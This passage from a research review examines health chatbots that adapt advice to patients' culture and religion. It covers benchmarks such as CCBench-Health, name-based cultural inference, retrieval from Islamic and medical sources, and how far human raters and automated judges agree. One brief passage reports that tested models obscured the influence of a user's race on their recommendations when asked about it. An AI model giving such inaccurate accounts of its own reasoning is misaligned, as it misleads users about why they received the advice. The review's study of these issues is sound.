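The checklist also doesn't test whether the medical advice is right. The grading instructions include "take your medication after you eat in the evening" as an example of respecting Ramadan. That could be good advice for someone who takes one tablet a day, but it would leave a patient on two daily doses of insulin without instructions for the dose before dawn.

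### Random values and a model that grades itself

Drawing values at random prevents the benchmark from treating all Afghans alike, which improves on tests that treat culture as a yes-or-no label. But people's practices don't follow from their values so neatly. In the Afghan list, fasting in Ramadan and eating halal food both depend only on religious adherence, so every Afghan persona does both or neither. The test therefore can't include a devout woman who eats halal food but doesn't fast because she has diabetes, although some people in the Dutch focus groups had accepted this exemption from fasting on religious grounds. Likewise, every Chinese persona who eats "hot" or "cold" foods to restore balance also avoids appointments on the 4th.

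GPT-5.2 wrote the conversations and the checklists, graded the replies and was also one of the models under test. It may pick up cues it wrote more easily, or favour replies phrased like its own. It had the highest avoid rate in every setting. Its grades agreed with those of two human annotators on only 62% and 64% of a sample of 50 replies. Self-preference can't explain why the other models also had much lower follow rates than avoid rates, but faulty checklists could, because all five models were graded against the same ones.

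The results are decent evidence that these models seldom adapted health advice to practices a patient had revealed earlier, but much weaker evidence that the models resist stereotypes. A more direct check would compare replies to the same question from two personas of the same culture, one who fasts and one who doesn't, and count how often the replies differ in the right way. The benchmark already uses the same questions for all ten personas in a culture, so the existing replies are probably enough for this comparison.

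### Names and other cues

A name is often the only cue a chatbot has, and the patient may not have typed it in that conversation. Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Presumed Cultural Identity*, cite an OpenAI analysis which found that ChatGPT's memory stored users' names more often than anything else. They gave 900 first names from 30 countries to models such as GPT-4o mini and Mistral Nemo, along with questions about food, clothing and traditions. They used an automated judge to assess whether each reply favoured one culture.

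When the user's name was Ali, replies favoured Turkish culture about 7% of the time, Iranian culture 5%, Moroccan culture 3% and Egyptian culture 2%, so most favoured none of these. The effect was stronger for some East Asian names. Jun is a common name in both Japan and the Philippines, but replies to someone called Jun favoured Japan 19.5% of the time and the Philippines 2.8%, so a Filipino called Jun would get Japanese suggestions about seven times as often as Filipino ones. Pawar and colleagues call this flattening, because the models treat a name that several cultures share as belonging to the dominant one.

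None of their questions was about health, where a wrong guess based on a name could do more harm than an unwanted recipe.

The way a test signals a user's identity can change its result. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared names, direct statements and earlier conversations as signals of a user's age, gender or race. The study collected about 10.5 million replies from seven models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B, and some of the questions were medical. In one example, Gemma 3 27B answered yes to a health question when it had no information about the user, and also when earlier conversations signalled the user's gender, whatever that gender was. It answered no to everyone who stated their gender in the first person. When the cue was a name, it answered yes only to users with a male name.

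Direct statements generally produced larger differences between groups than subtler cues did. Weeber and colleagues therefore warn against drawing conclusions from a single type of cue, especially one that people rarely use. They also compared human-written conversations with model-written ones, and they cite research in which model-written personas overused racial markers. GPT-5.2 wrote every conversation in CCBench-Health, so the personas there may signal their culture more plainly than real patients do. If so, the models would do even worse with real patients.

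An inference can also override something the user has said. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, had simulated users state their age, gender, race or social class and then talk about interests stereotypically linked to a different group. In one conversation, a man discussed clothing design, and Gemma 2 9B came to treat him as a woman. All three models tested, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, made such mistakes about gender. If models make the same mistake about religion, a woman who says she doesn't fast and later asks for iftar recipes for her parents might get advice for someone who is fasting. Neplenbroek and colleagues argue that a model should keep to what the user has stated and stay neutral about the rest. They reduced the errors by adjusting the models' internal representations, which clinics using a commercial chatbot usually can't do.

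### Personalisation against stereotyping

The same inference can seem helpful to one person and insulting to another, so researchers disagree about when a model should act on it. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) distinguish personalization from stereotyping by what the user appears to want. A student who asks for university recommendations and adds "keep in mind, I am Black" is probably asking for tailored advice. A student who mentions volunteering for an organisation that serves Black communities may not be. The models tested, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, shifted their recommendations in both cases, though less in the second. When the simulated students asked whether race had influenced the answer, the models tended to obscure its influence.

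This distinction works less well in medicine. A patient who writes that she has felt dizzy since noon and last ate before dawn may not be asking for advice about fasting, but a chatbot would be negligent to ignore the missed meals. A safer rule is to use any detail that affects treatment and tell the patient about it. The chatbot could say it has assumed she is fasting because she last ate before dawn, so that she can correct it, and also give the advice that applies if she isn't. Pawar and colleagues also want models to disclose their assumptions.

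Refusing to infer anything can also disadvantage some users. When Kantharuban and colleagues removed every sign of race, the recommendations still suited white users best, and other users had to reveal more about themselves to get equally suitable ones. CCBench-Health shows a similar pattern in health advice. With no information, GPT-5.2 met 47.3% of the recommendations for practices that patients avoid and 3.5% of those for practices that they follow. The standard answer suits a patient who eats lunch every day, so a patient who fasts has to say so to get suitable advice.

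Tailoring can also change an answer in ways nobody asked for. *Dr. Bias* (2025) compared medical answers for simulated patients of different ages, sexes and ethnicities, and found that the advice for Indigenous patients was harder to read.

### What patients think of tailored answers

Few studies ask the people a reply is meant for to rate it. In *Evaluating the Cultural Relevance of AI Therapist Responses for Chinese American Caregivers* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 36 Chinese Americans who look after older relatives rated GPT-4o's replies to messages written by community partners. They rated the replies higher for cultural competence, empathy and cultural relevance when the prompt included cultural context. Xie, Zhai and colleagues (2025) report a similar benefit for Chinese American caregivers in *Cultural Prompting Improves the Empathy and Cultural Responsiveness of GPT-Generated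 Therapy Responses*. Many of the same researchers worked on both papers, so the second isn't independent confirmation.

The caregivers' ratings show that people in a group can prefer replies written with that group in mind, but not that the replies suited each caregiver's own habits, because the messages came from other people.

In *Cultural Relevance and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Techniques* (Demetry, Carlbring and Andersson, 2026), 128 Arabic-speaking immigrants and refugees rated therapy exercises without knowing who had adapted them. AI had translated and adapted some of the texts in June 2025, and a psychologist from Syria had spent four and a half hours on the others. Each person rated two texts. In the first round, people rated the AI versions as more culturally relevant, but the source of the text explained only about 4.5% of the variation in scores. Cultural relevance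 scores did not differ in the second round, nor did acceptability scores in either round.

That is encouraging for clinics that can't afford a specialist, but nobody rated an unadapted translation, so the study can't show that cultural adaptation helped. The raters all spoke Arabic but had varied backgrounds. Thirty were born in Syria, 27 in Iraq and 23 in Sweden, and others came from Lebanon, Morocco and elsewhere. A single text for "Arabic speakers" therefore has to make assumptions about people whose backgrounds differ.

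Digital health studies rarely compare a tailored programme with an untailored one. *Tailoring in eHealth lifestyle interventions targeting people with cardiometabolic conditions* reviewed 27 programmes for people with a lower socioeconomic position, and only four had been compared with an untailored version. When researchers test design choices, the effects can be small. *A randomized factorial experiment to optimize the design of a culturally tailored...* tested several predictions about the persona and manner of a breast-screening chatbot for Black women. Only the prediction that a doctor persona would increase trust reached statistical significance (p = 0.04).

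### Asking the patient

Human therapists face the same problem, even when they share a patient's background. *Meaning-centered psychotherapy for Chinese caregivers of patients with advanced cancer* describes a programme in Hong Kong whose therapists all grew up there and spoke Cantonese. One caregiver said this wasn't enough, because therapists also had to understand how filial piety, the duty to one's parents, works in families like hers. A psychologist warned that therapists "need to ask, not assume", since some Hong Kong families are very traditional and others more Westernised. The programme trained its therapists to ask, "How is filial piety expressed in your family?"

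Knowing what to ask a patient takes some cultural knowledge. A therapist who had never heard of filial piety, for example, wouldn't think to ask about it. A chatbot could likewise use what it knows about a culture to choose its questions rather than assume the answers. Current models may not do this readily. In *Are You Qualified, ChatGPT?*, therapy supervisors rated a GPT model's cultural competence as moderate and said it could have explored the client's cultural context further.

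A chatbot can make assumptions in its questions too, for example by asking only people with Muslim names whether they are fasting. It could instead ask everyone who takes a glucose-lowering drug whether they will be eating and drinking at their usual times. That covers Ramadan, Yom Kippur, a Nepali patient's fast for spiritual cleansing and a crash diet, and the patient doesn't have to disclose a religion. For medicines with animal ingredients, it could ask whether there is anything the patient avoids eating or taking.

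Each question also takes time and patience from the patient. *Ask or Answer* (2026) tested a system that decides when to question someone who holds a false belief about health and when to answer. Only six people compared it with a simpler method, and one preferred the simpler method because it was easier to process and less confrontational. Repeating a question that a patient has already answered would annoy her. In an emergency, the chatbot should give urgent advice first.

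When only two answers are likely, a chatbot can skip the question and cover both, with one schedule for a patient who is fasting and one for a patient who isn't. This works for a single daily tablet, but it gets confusing with three medicines, and a patient could follow the wrong schedule.

A patient's past statements are useful but can go out of date, so a chatbot that has a record of the patient fasting last Ramadan should check before it changes a dose. It could say, "You fasted last Ramadan. Are you planning to fast this year?" A preference that seldom changes, such as avoiding pork, needs less checking.

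No published study appears to have compared health advice from a chatbot that asks about religious practice with advice from one that infers it. CCBench-Health can't easily make this comparison, because it grades a single reply and marks it down for leaving out an accommodation. A chatbot that asked a patient whether she was fasting before giving her a schedule would probably fail the accommodation item. A fairer test would let the simulated patient answer the question and then grade the advice that followed.

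## Supplying models with medical and religious sources

Once a patient's plan to fast has come up, a chatbot still needs the right dose and religious ruling. It can rely on what the model learned in training, or its developer can add retrieval-augmented generation, which fetches passages from chosen sources and gives them to the model before it answers. These sources can be newer than the training text, so a hospital could have added the Jehovah's Witnesses' announcement about blood on the day it came out.

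### From one question to two sources

Suppose the woman takes her sulfonylurea twice a day and asks whether she can fast in Ramadan and how to take her tablets. The dose has to come from a clinical guideline and the ruling from a religious authority, such as the 2009 resolution of the International Islamic Fiqh Academy. The developer first cuts both documents into short chunks. *Transformer Tafsir at QIAS 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a system for exam questions on Islam that uses chunks of about 200 tokens (words or parts of words). Neighbouring chunks share 20 tokens, which lowers the risk of separating a sentence from its context.

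A second model converts each chunk and the question into lists of numbers, 768 per list in that system, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The software then compares the question's list with each passage's list by cosine similarity. It multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the results and divides by the product of the lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. With only two numbers per list, a question at (3, 4) and a passage at (4, 3) would score 24 ÷ (5 × 5), or 0.96, while a passage at (4, −3) would score 0. The system also runs a keyword search, which helps with exact terms such as drug names. Another model then narrows the candidates, which can number in the hundreds, to five passages.

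Much of the woman's question is about tablets, so a single search could return five passages from the guideline and no ruling. It is safer to search each source separately. *Ansari* (Kadous, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version of the Islamic chatbot that took part in the essay comparison. It has separate search tools for the Quran, hadith, an encyclopedia of Islamic law and commentary on the Quran. The model chooses a tool, reads the results and can search again, up to ten times per question. None of the four tools searches a clinical guideline, so Ansari would need a fifth to answer the woman's question properly.

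Finally, the software puts the question and the passages into one prompt, and the model writes its reply. If everything works, the reply cites the guideline and tells her to keep the sunset dose and reduce the one before dawn. It then explains that the ruling under the 2009 resolution depends on how well controlled her diabetes is and whether she lives alone, and asks about both.

### Where retrieval can fail

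The search may return the wrong passage. Advice on taking metformin twice a day closely resembles her question, but metformin doses usually don't need to be reduced. Splitting a document in the wrong place can also cause errors. If one chunk contains the ruling that a patient must fast and the next says this applies only if her diabetes is stable, the chatbot could tell a patient with unstable diabetes that she has to fast.

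The model can also misstate the right passage, such as by turning "reduce the dose" into "skip the dose". *Investigating Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Quranic Studies* (Khalila, Nasution and colleagues, 2025) used a scoring method that helps to separate such errors from search failures. People with knowledge of Quranic studies rated 13 open models on whether the retrieved material was relevant and whether the answer was faithful to it. A reply that accurately repeats the metformin advice would score badly on relevance but well on faithfulness, so the developer would know to fix the search rather than the model.

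Retrieval can't supply rulings from a school of law that is missing from the collection. Ansari's instructions describe it as an assistant in the Sunni tradition, so a Shia patient would be better served by a chatbot such as WisQu. Ahmad (2026), in *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models*, lists WisQu as built for Shia users. Even among the Sunni schools, Ansari leans towards Shafi'i answers on IslamicMMLU, although it is instructed not to declare one legitimate position correct. Ahmad also warns that a chatbot designed to give one fluent answer tends to make a disputed ruling look like a consensus. Labelling each ruling with its school would at least let patients see that their own school's ruling may differ.

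Two good sources can also conflict. Ordinary retrieval looks for relevant passages without checking whether they contradict each other, as *ARCagent* (2026) points out. The paper's system answers questions about chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS) from ten sources, using a registry of which sources disagree on which claims. A registry for Ramadan could record that the 2009 resolution and the IDF-DAR guidance differ on when a patient is excused from fasting, and that Orabi and colleagues dispute the evidence behind the IDF-DAR calculator. Specialists would have to write and update these entries.

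*When AI Is Your Pastor* reports that comparing perspectives helps with secondary points of Christian doctrine but can be counterproductive in urgent pastoral situations. It is probably also counterproductive when a fasting woman's blood glucose has fallen to 60 mg/dL at four in the afternoon. She needs to be told to eat before she is told how the schools of Islamic law differ.

Some sources conflict because one is older. Religious rulings can take years to write. *AI, Brain Death Detection, and Islamic Law* reports that a 2018 North American fatwa on organ donation followed two years of deliberation. A system should therefore store the date of every passage. Jointly backed guidance, such as the Ramadan advice that Diabetes UK and the British Islamic Medical Association (2024) launched in January 2024, may contain fewer conflicts, but it can also go out of date.

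### How much retrieval helps

The clearest gains come from small models. In *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering* (2026), Bhatia, Mubarak and colleagues wrote 3,810 short-answer questions about Islam, in Arabic and English, and had an automated judge mark the replies. Qwen3 4B got 21.9% right unaided, 38.9% when the software gave it verses from the Quran, and 48.9% when it could run its own searches and read individual verses before answering. The best combination, Fanar-2 27B with the same search tools, reached 57.3%.

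Bhatia and colleagues did not include medicine among their 12 question categories. They also left out questions with several valid answers across the schools of law, including many that a patient might ask about fasting or treatment.

Retrieval seems to add less to a strong model. On the IslamicMMLU leaderboard in May 2026, Ansari scored 94.2% overall and Gemini 3 Flash 93.8%. On Islamic law, Ansari scored 87.2% and Gemini 89.1%, even though Ansari can search an encyclopedia of about 18,000 pages. On *IslamicLegalBench*, a version of Ansari built on Gemini 3.1 Pro hallucinated in 21.4% of answers and GPT-5 in 21.3%, but Ansari challenged false premises 96.1% of the time, compared with 82.4% for GPT-5. Neither comparison isolates the effect of retrieval, because the systems use different underlying models.

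### Tibbe-AG and Prophetic medicine

In *From RAG to Agentic*, Sayeed, Alam and colleagues (2025) presented Tibbe-AG, a system that applies retrieval to Prophetic medicine, the remedies that Muslim tradition links to the Quran and Muhammad. They turned remedies from two books into about 120 questions of the form "What Prophetic remedy is recommended for this ailment?" and kept 30, which covered food, herbs, prayers, hygiene and wounds.

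Three small models answered each question under three set-ups. In the direct set-up, the model received only the question. In the second, it also received passages from classical texts. In the third, it received the question, the passages and its own draft answer, with instructions to check the draft against the passages, explain how the remedy might work and flag anything unsafe.

Four automated judges (GPT-4.5, o4-mini, Claude 4 and Gemini) rated the answers for correctness, completeness, conciseness, helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. An answer's score is the average of its six ratings, each scaled from 0 to 1, except that a wrong answer scores 0. The table shows the mean scores across the judges.

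| Model | Direct | Retrieval | Retrieval and self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.83 |

Sayeed and colleagues report that retrieval improved factual accuracy by 13% and that self-critique added another 10%. In the table, self-critique adds 10 or 11 points, which fits the reported figure, but retrieval adds 23 or 24. The 13% matches the average gain from retrieval when o4-mini was the judge, but the gain was about 31 points when the judge was Claude 4 or Gemini. These are all combined scores, so it is unclear whether the 13% measures factual accuracy.

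A large gain from retrieval is also unsurprising, because the questions are about what certain texts recommend, and retrieval gives the model such texts.

The main limit is that an answer can agree perfectly with a classical remedy that doesn't work. Only medical evidence can show whether a remedy helps. Harmlessness is one of the six ratings, so an answer with full marks on the other five and the lowest possible mark for harmlessness would score 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83, the same as the best average in the table.

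The self-critique step doesn't fill this gap, because the system searches only classical texts. Its sample answer on stomach worms recommends black seed and cites a study of thymoquinone, a compound in the seed. The model must have produced that citation from memory, which is also how models produce invented references. The same answer warns people with ulcers about raw garlic, which is useful if correct, but no doctor checked the answers.

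### Reporting a remedy without endorsing it

A chatbot can describe a tradition accurately and still be clear about the medicine. If the woman asks whether she can take honey for her diabetes because the Quran recommends it, a good reply would tell her that the Quran describes honey as containing healing for people but doesn't mention diabetes. It would also explain that honey is mostly sugar and raises blood glucose, so it can't replace her tablets, and that any she eats at iftar counts towards the meal's carbohydrate.

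This reply doesn't belittle the verse or treat it as clinical evidence. The developer can make such replies more likely by requiring a religious source for each statement about the tradition and a medical source for each statement about what a remedy does. Under this rule, a classical book could not be used as proof that black seed treats kidney stones. If the search finds no medical evidence, the chatbot should tell the patient so.

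### Knowing a culture and respecting it

Accurate sources may not make a chatbot respectful. For *AdaCultureSafe*, Kang, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 4,800 short descriptions of customs in 22 countries. For each description, they used a model to write roughly five multiple-choice questions to test knowledge and five offensive requests to test respect. One request asks the chatbot to argue that the Chinese concern with "face" (honour or reputation) should give way to Western directness. Two automated judges rated how respectful the replies were.

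| Model | Knowledge | Respect | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.6% | 55.6 | −0.05 |
| Mistral 7B | 80.7% | 54.2 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.1% | 59.9 | 0.02 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that a model was most respectful about the customs it knew best, and 0 would mean no such pattern. The researchers also gave models false information about customs. The models' answers became much less accurate but stayed as respectful or became more so.

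The correlations probably understate any link between knowledge of a custom and respect for it. The models scored well on most customs, so their scores varied little, and five questions per custom measure knowledge only roughly. The requests were also deliberately offensive, and a model that criticises ancestor worship on request might still answer a Vietnamese patient politely.

Kang and colleagues then tried to connect the two abilities through further training rather than retrieval. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on pairs of replies to prefer one that was respectful and used knowledge of the custom over one that was offensive, generic or both. Its respect score rose by 12.0 points to 67.6, but its knowledge score rose by only 0.2.

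All the training examples were about China, yet respect rose by 12.6 points for China and by 9.5 to 14.7 points for the other countries. The model seems to have learned a better general way of handling offensive requests, because examples about China couldn't have taught it about Mexico. This suggests that developers need to train and test a health chatbot's manner separately from its sources. Similarly, when prompts stated a patient's norms, the models often failed to act on them.

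Supplying religious material can introduce a stereotype. *An Ubuntu-Guided Large Language Model Framework for Cognitive Behavioral Mental Health Dialogue* (2026) describes counselling dialogues for South Africa. Because most South Africans are Christian, the developers assumed the client probably was too. They had a model decide which of the counsellor's replies would benefit from scripture, then added verses to roughly 70% of those. A chatbot trained on these dialogues might offer Bible verses to a Hindu client who had never mentioned religion.

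### Chatbots built with religious or community bodies

Religious authorities already run chatbots that give rulings. Ahmad describes Virtual Ifta, from Dubai's Islamic affairs department, which answers a fixed set of common questions, and robots in the Grand Mosque in Mecca that can connect pilgrims to a scholar by video. *IslamicLegalBench* reports that Saudi Arabia's Fatwa Robot uses only rulings that scholars have already verified. This limits made-up rulings, but a patient taking an unusual combination of drugs may find no ruling that fits. A scholar could help her with the ruling but not the dose, so a health version would also need a pharmacist on call.

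Ansari has had the most use by ordinary people, with more than 140,000 conversations by March 2026. People rated its answers to 34 questions during Ramadan at 4.41 out of 5 on average and found no hallucinations, but with so few questions, the true hallucination rate could be as high as about 8%. Of 1,914 pieces of user feedback reviewed, 85.5% were positive. One serious complaint was that Ansari had given the previous year's dates for Ramadan, which could lead a patient to change her tablets on the wrong day. These evaluations covered religious answers and user satisfaction, not medical accuracy.

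The closest faith-specific health chatbot is YAQIN, which combines retrieval from Islamic sources with a journal for Muslim women in the UK who are seeking mental health care. Before building it, Zaraket and Mougenot (2026) interviewed seven Muslim women and seven mental health experts. Four women and one expert then tried it. They praised it for helping users express themselves and trust therapy, and asked for more languages. A test with five people can reveal design problems but is too small to show whether the chatbot improves health.

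Community projects outside religion have gone further. *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* describes a Chinese chatbot planned in Beijing in 2024 with help from 16 community health workers and 20 patients and caregivers. The patients had trouble starting a conversation and correcting the chatbot's mistakes, so the developers redesigned the dialogue for people with low literacy before testing it in a randomised controlled trial. *Addressing Health Disparities through Community Engagement in Artificial Intelligence-Driven Prevention Science* reports work in Colorado with Latino communities and a local health centre to adapt chatbots for screening and chronic disease. For *Chatbot-assisted self-assessment (CASA)*, Nadarzynski, Knights and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,287 people in the UK to plan a sexual health chatbot for ethnic minorities.

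Religious and patient groups have contributed to earlier digital health projects. *Community-based participatory design of a decade* describes a heart-health app that researchers designed with Black churches in the United States. In Senegal, the health ministry and a diabetes patients' association worked with UN agencies on mRamadan, which sends advice on fasting to people's phones. According to the ITU, the UN telecommunications agency, mRamadan grew from just over 1,000 users in 2014 to more than 200,000. Both projects reached people through organisations they already knew, though neither is a generative chatbot. No published trial appears to have tested a generative health chatbot built with a mosque, church, temple or other religious body.

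## How far reviewers and automated judges agree

A health chatbot built with a mosque or a church will need people to grade its replies, but few people can grade a whole reply. A diabetes specialist would probably catch a dangerous dose but might accept a false claim about Islam, while a scholar of Islamic law could easily catch the false claim and miss the dose. Neither can judge for the patient whether the reply respects her decision, and nor can another Muslim patient, given how much the participants in the Dutch focus groups differed.

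Health researchers seldom combine these kinds of knowledge on one panel. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviews 71 studies, published up to July 2025, in which people graded models' replies. In 51 of them, clinicians from a single specialty did all the grading, and 20 of those 51 used only one or two clinicians. Nine studies had mixed panels, some of which included patients, midwives or students.

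Yang and colleagues sort the grading criteria into accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity, safety and consistency. Religion and culture would mostly come under the part of relevance that covers whether a reply suits the person's characteristics and situation, which only eight studies assessed. Twelve studies looked at potential harm. Four checked whether the information was current, which is how a grader would catch an outdated answer about Jehovah's Witnesses and blood. The limitation the studies reported most often was their graders' subjectivity. The review included only studies in English, and 70 of the 71 tested ChatGPT.

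### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the share of replies on which two raters give the same verdict. It can be high without showing much, since two raters who call every reply safe will always agree. Kappa adjusts for the agreement expected by chance, but it can be very low when nearly all the replies get the same verdict, as with the safety scores in the Ramadan study. In the invented example below, two reviewers check 100 mostly safe replies for unsafe advice, then another 100, about half of which are unsafe.

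| | Mostly safe replies | Evenly mixed replies |
|---|---|---|
| Both say safe | 91 | 46 |
| Both say unsafe | 1 | 46 |
| Only the first reviewer says unsafe | 4 | 4 |
| Only the second reviewer says unsafe | 4 | 4 |
| Raw agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 90.5% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.16 | 0.84 |

On the mostly safe replies, each reviewer says "safe" 95 times out of 100. By chance, they would both say "safe" on 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, of the replies and both say "unsafe" on another 0.25%, for a total of 90.5%. They agree on 92%, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.16.

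That low figure partly reflects real disagreement, because the reviewers flagged nine replies between them and agreed on only one. But it is also sensitive to small changes: if they had agreed on one more of the unsafe replies, with each still flagging five, kappa would have risen to 0.37. Researchers who publish a kappa for a rare fault should also publish the counts.

For CCBench, the benchmark of invented patients from six cultures, Varadarajan and colleagues had two annotators judge whether the patients' earlier conversations openly revealed their culture. The annotators agreed 98% of the time, but the paper doesn't report kappa. If they judged 50 conversations, and one annotator said "yes" once while the other never did, kappa would be 0 despite 98% agreement.

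Some studies instead use Krippendorff's alpha, which is calculated by dividing the observed disagreement by the disagreement expected by chance and subtracting the result from 1. By convention, ratings with an alpha of at least 0.8 are considered reliable, and those with an alpha between 0.667 and 0.8 support only tentative conclusions.

### The published figures

The studies asked their raters different questions, so the table includes the question.

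| Study | What the raters judged | Sample | Agreement between two people | Agreement between a person and the automated judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atif and colleagues, English | Match with a reference ruling | 48 | Alpha 0.82 | Alpha 0.77 |
| Atif and colleagues, Arabic | Match with a reference ruling | 48 | Alpha 0.69 | Alpha 0.68 |
| Bhatia and colleagues | Whether a short answer about Islam was correct | 200 | Kappa 0.51 | 79% raw |
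| Varadarajan and colleagues | Fit with a patient's practices | 50 | 74% raw | 62% and 64% raw |
| Haji Mohammad Rezaei and Shakeri | Whether an explanation drew on the patient's culture | 50 | Kappa 0.76 | Not reported |
| Testoni and Calixto | Match with a reference medical answer | 82 | No second person | Kappa 0.78 (89% raw) |

Neither kappa from the two counterfactual studies (0.76 and 0.78) measures agreement between two clinicians. Haji Mohammad Rezaei and Shakeri had two people, whom they don't describe as clinicians, decide whether a model's explanation referred to the patient's identity or region. GPT-5.2 then applied the same rule to all the explanations. The kappa of 0.76 between the two people suggests that the rule is clear enough to follow. It doesn't show that GPT-5.2 applied it as they did, or that anyone agreed on the medical content.

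Testoni and Calixto compared one intensive care clinician's judgments of 82 replies with GPT-5-mini's, and the two disagreed on about nine. Without a second clinician, nobody can tell whether GPT-5-mini was wrong about those nine or whether doctors would also have disagreed about them. The researchers warn against expecting the same agreement in other areas of medicine.

Agreement was lower on cultural fit. The two people in the CCBench check disagreed on about a quarter of the replies, and the automated judge disagreed with each of them on more than a third. The paper doesn't give a kappa here either. If every rater had approved half of the replies, kappa would be 0.48 between the two people and 0.24 to 0.28 between the judge and each person. If they had approved only 29%, about the share of recommendations that GPT-5.2 met in the main test, the judge's kappa with each person would be roughly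 0.1. Varadarajan and colleagues call their scoring a robust proxy for human judgement, but that is too strong a claim for these figures.

Raters seem to agree more about a fixed medical answer than about cultural fit, though the comparison involves different people doing different tasks. Agreement may depend more on having something definite to compare a reply with than on whether the subject is medicine or religion. For *SAHM* (2026), a benchmark on Islamic finance and religious rulings, two experts scored 200 Arabic answers with the same detailed scoring guide and reached a kappa of 0.84. Atif and colleagues' English raters, who also had a reference answer, agreed nearly as closely. But the kappa of 0.51 in Bhatia and colleagues' study shows that people can disagree a good deal even about short answers.

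### Agreement with a wrong answer key

High agreement between reviewers and an automated judge doesn't make their scores correct if the reference answer is wrong. Atif and colleagues had their judge score only how close a reply was to the reference ruling, which requires no knowledge of Islamic law. If the reference attributes a Maliki ruling to the Hanafi school, two reviewers and the judge can agree perfectly while all marking a correct reply wrong.

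GPT-4o also had several roles in that study. It turned the encyclopedia's rulings into questions and answers, translated them into English, answered the questions and graded the responses. Native Arabic speakers checked the questions and answers, which reduces the risk of errors in the answer key. But Abdelaal and colleagues raise the concern that the evaluation is circular, because a model may score well when the reference answers are phrased as it would phrase them.

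Abdelaal and colleagues report that a professor at Al-Azhar University reviewed a sample of 213 questions on Islamic law from their benchmark, IslamicMMLU. The professor approved 207 of them (97.2%) and asked for small changes to three of the other six. If all 4,000 questions on Islamic law have faults at that rate, about 113 need correction or removal. That rate is low for a benchmark of this size, but the review didn't cover the questions on the Quran or hadith.

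The 97.2% is one professor's approval rate, so it can't show whether a second scholar would have agreed. The professor saw each question with its proposed answer, and it is easier to accept a plausible answer than to produce the same one independently. Al-Azhar also commissioned the encyclopedia the questions are based on, and a Maliki scholar trained elsewhere might dispute how it summarises the Maliki school.

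### Choosing an automated judge

An automated judge that agrees well with human raters in one language may agree less well in another. Atif and colleagues also tried Claude 3.5 Haiku as a judge, and its alpha with the human raters was 0.73 in English but only 0.46 in Arabic. GPT-4o agreed with the Arabic raters almost as well as they agreed with each other, but the raters' alpha with each other was 0.69, barely above the threshold for tentative conclusions. GPT-4o's lower scores on Islamic law in Arabic are therefore less certain than its English scores.

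Automated judges also differ in which errors they penalize. For *IslamicTurathBench* (August 2026), a benchmark on the Islamic scholarly tradition, a reviewer with master's-level training in Islamic studies compared five candidate judges on 20 items. GPT-5.2 reasoned well about partial credit but was somewhat lenient about mismatches with the source text, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was stricter about them. The researchers used both, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro settle cases where their scores differed by more than 0.2.

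Using a strict judge alongside a lenient one is sensible when a single altered word can change a verse. But the third model is used only when the first two disagree, so it can't catch a mistake they both make. The reviewer also saw every judge's score and explanation side by side, so a persuasive explanation may have influenced which judge seemed right. The choice was based on only twenty items and one reviewer.

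The judge's instructions also need to suit the question. Testoni and Calixto told their judge to accept a class of drugs when the reference answer named one drug in that class. That is reasonable for an exam question about an infection. In a Ramadan test, a judge following the same rule could accept "a sulfonylurea" when the answer key said gliclazide, even though the choice between drugs in that class matters during a fast.

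An overall agreement figure also doesn't show which way a judge errs. If 5% of replies are unsafe, a judge that passes every reply will agree with a perfect clinician 95% of the time but miss every unsafe one. For medical safety, the more useful figure is the share of replies failed by clinicians that the judge also fails.

### When the model's answers are unstable

Graders can agree completely about a model's answer even if a different question layout would change it. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, examined this problem in surveys that researchers use to decide which culture's values a model's answers reflect. They put 180 opinion questions to five models that are now old (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large). They then reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for an option's text instead of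 its number.

These changes, which should make no difference, often shifted the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a four-point question, that is about a third of one step. A finding that a model's values are closer to Jordan's than to France's may therefore reflect the layout of the questions.

Khan and colleagues also told the models to answer as people from particular countries. The distance between models' and people's answers was on average 6.14 times the distance between the answers of people from different countries. A prompt optimised on real survey answers cut this ratio to 1.94, so people from another country were still a better guide to a country's answers than the model was. If a developer can't find Afghan patients for a panel, a model told to answer as one may not be an adequate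 substitute.

Earlier researchers had reported that GPT-4o values human lives differently by nationality. In their last experiment, Khan and colleagues also found unequal preferences when the model had to favour one of two countries, but when they added a neutral option, it chose neutral in every comparison. The forced choice between "adherent" and "resistant" patients has the same weakness, though a neutral answer doesn't prove that a model is unbiased.

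The experiments used opinion surveys and job applications, so they don't show how unstable free-text health advice is. The researchers accept that cultural preferences may be stable in some narrow circumstances. They recommend that evaluators publish their plans before running a test and have others try to overturn the results by making small changes to the method.

### Who should choose the religious reviewers

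If a developer picks only one scholar, the answer key will probably reflect that scholar's school and training. Mushtaq and colleagues propose a panel of three to five Islamic scholars for each prompt, drawn from different schools, regions and specialisms. They plan this for future work, and their published scores came from an automated judge.

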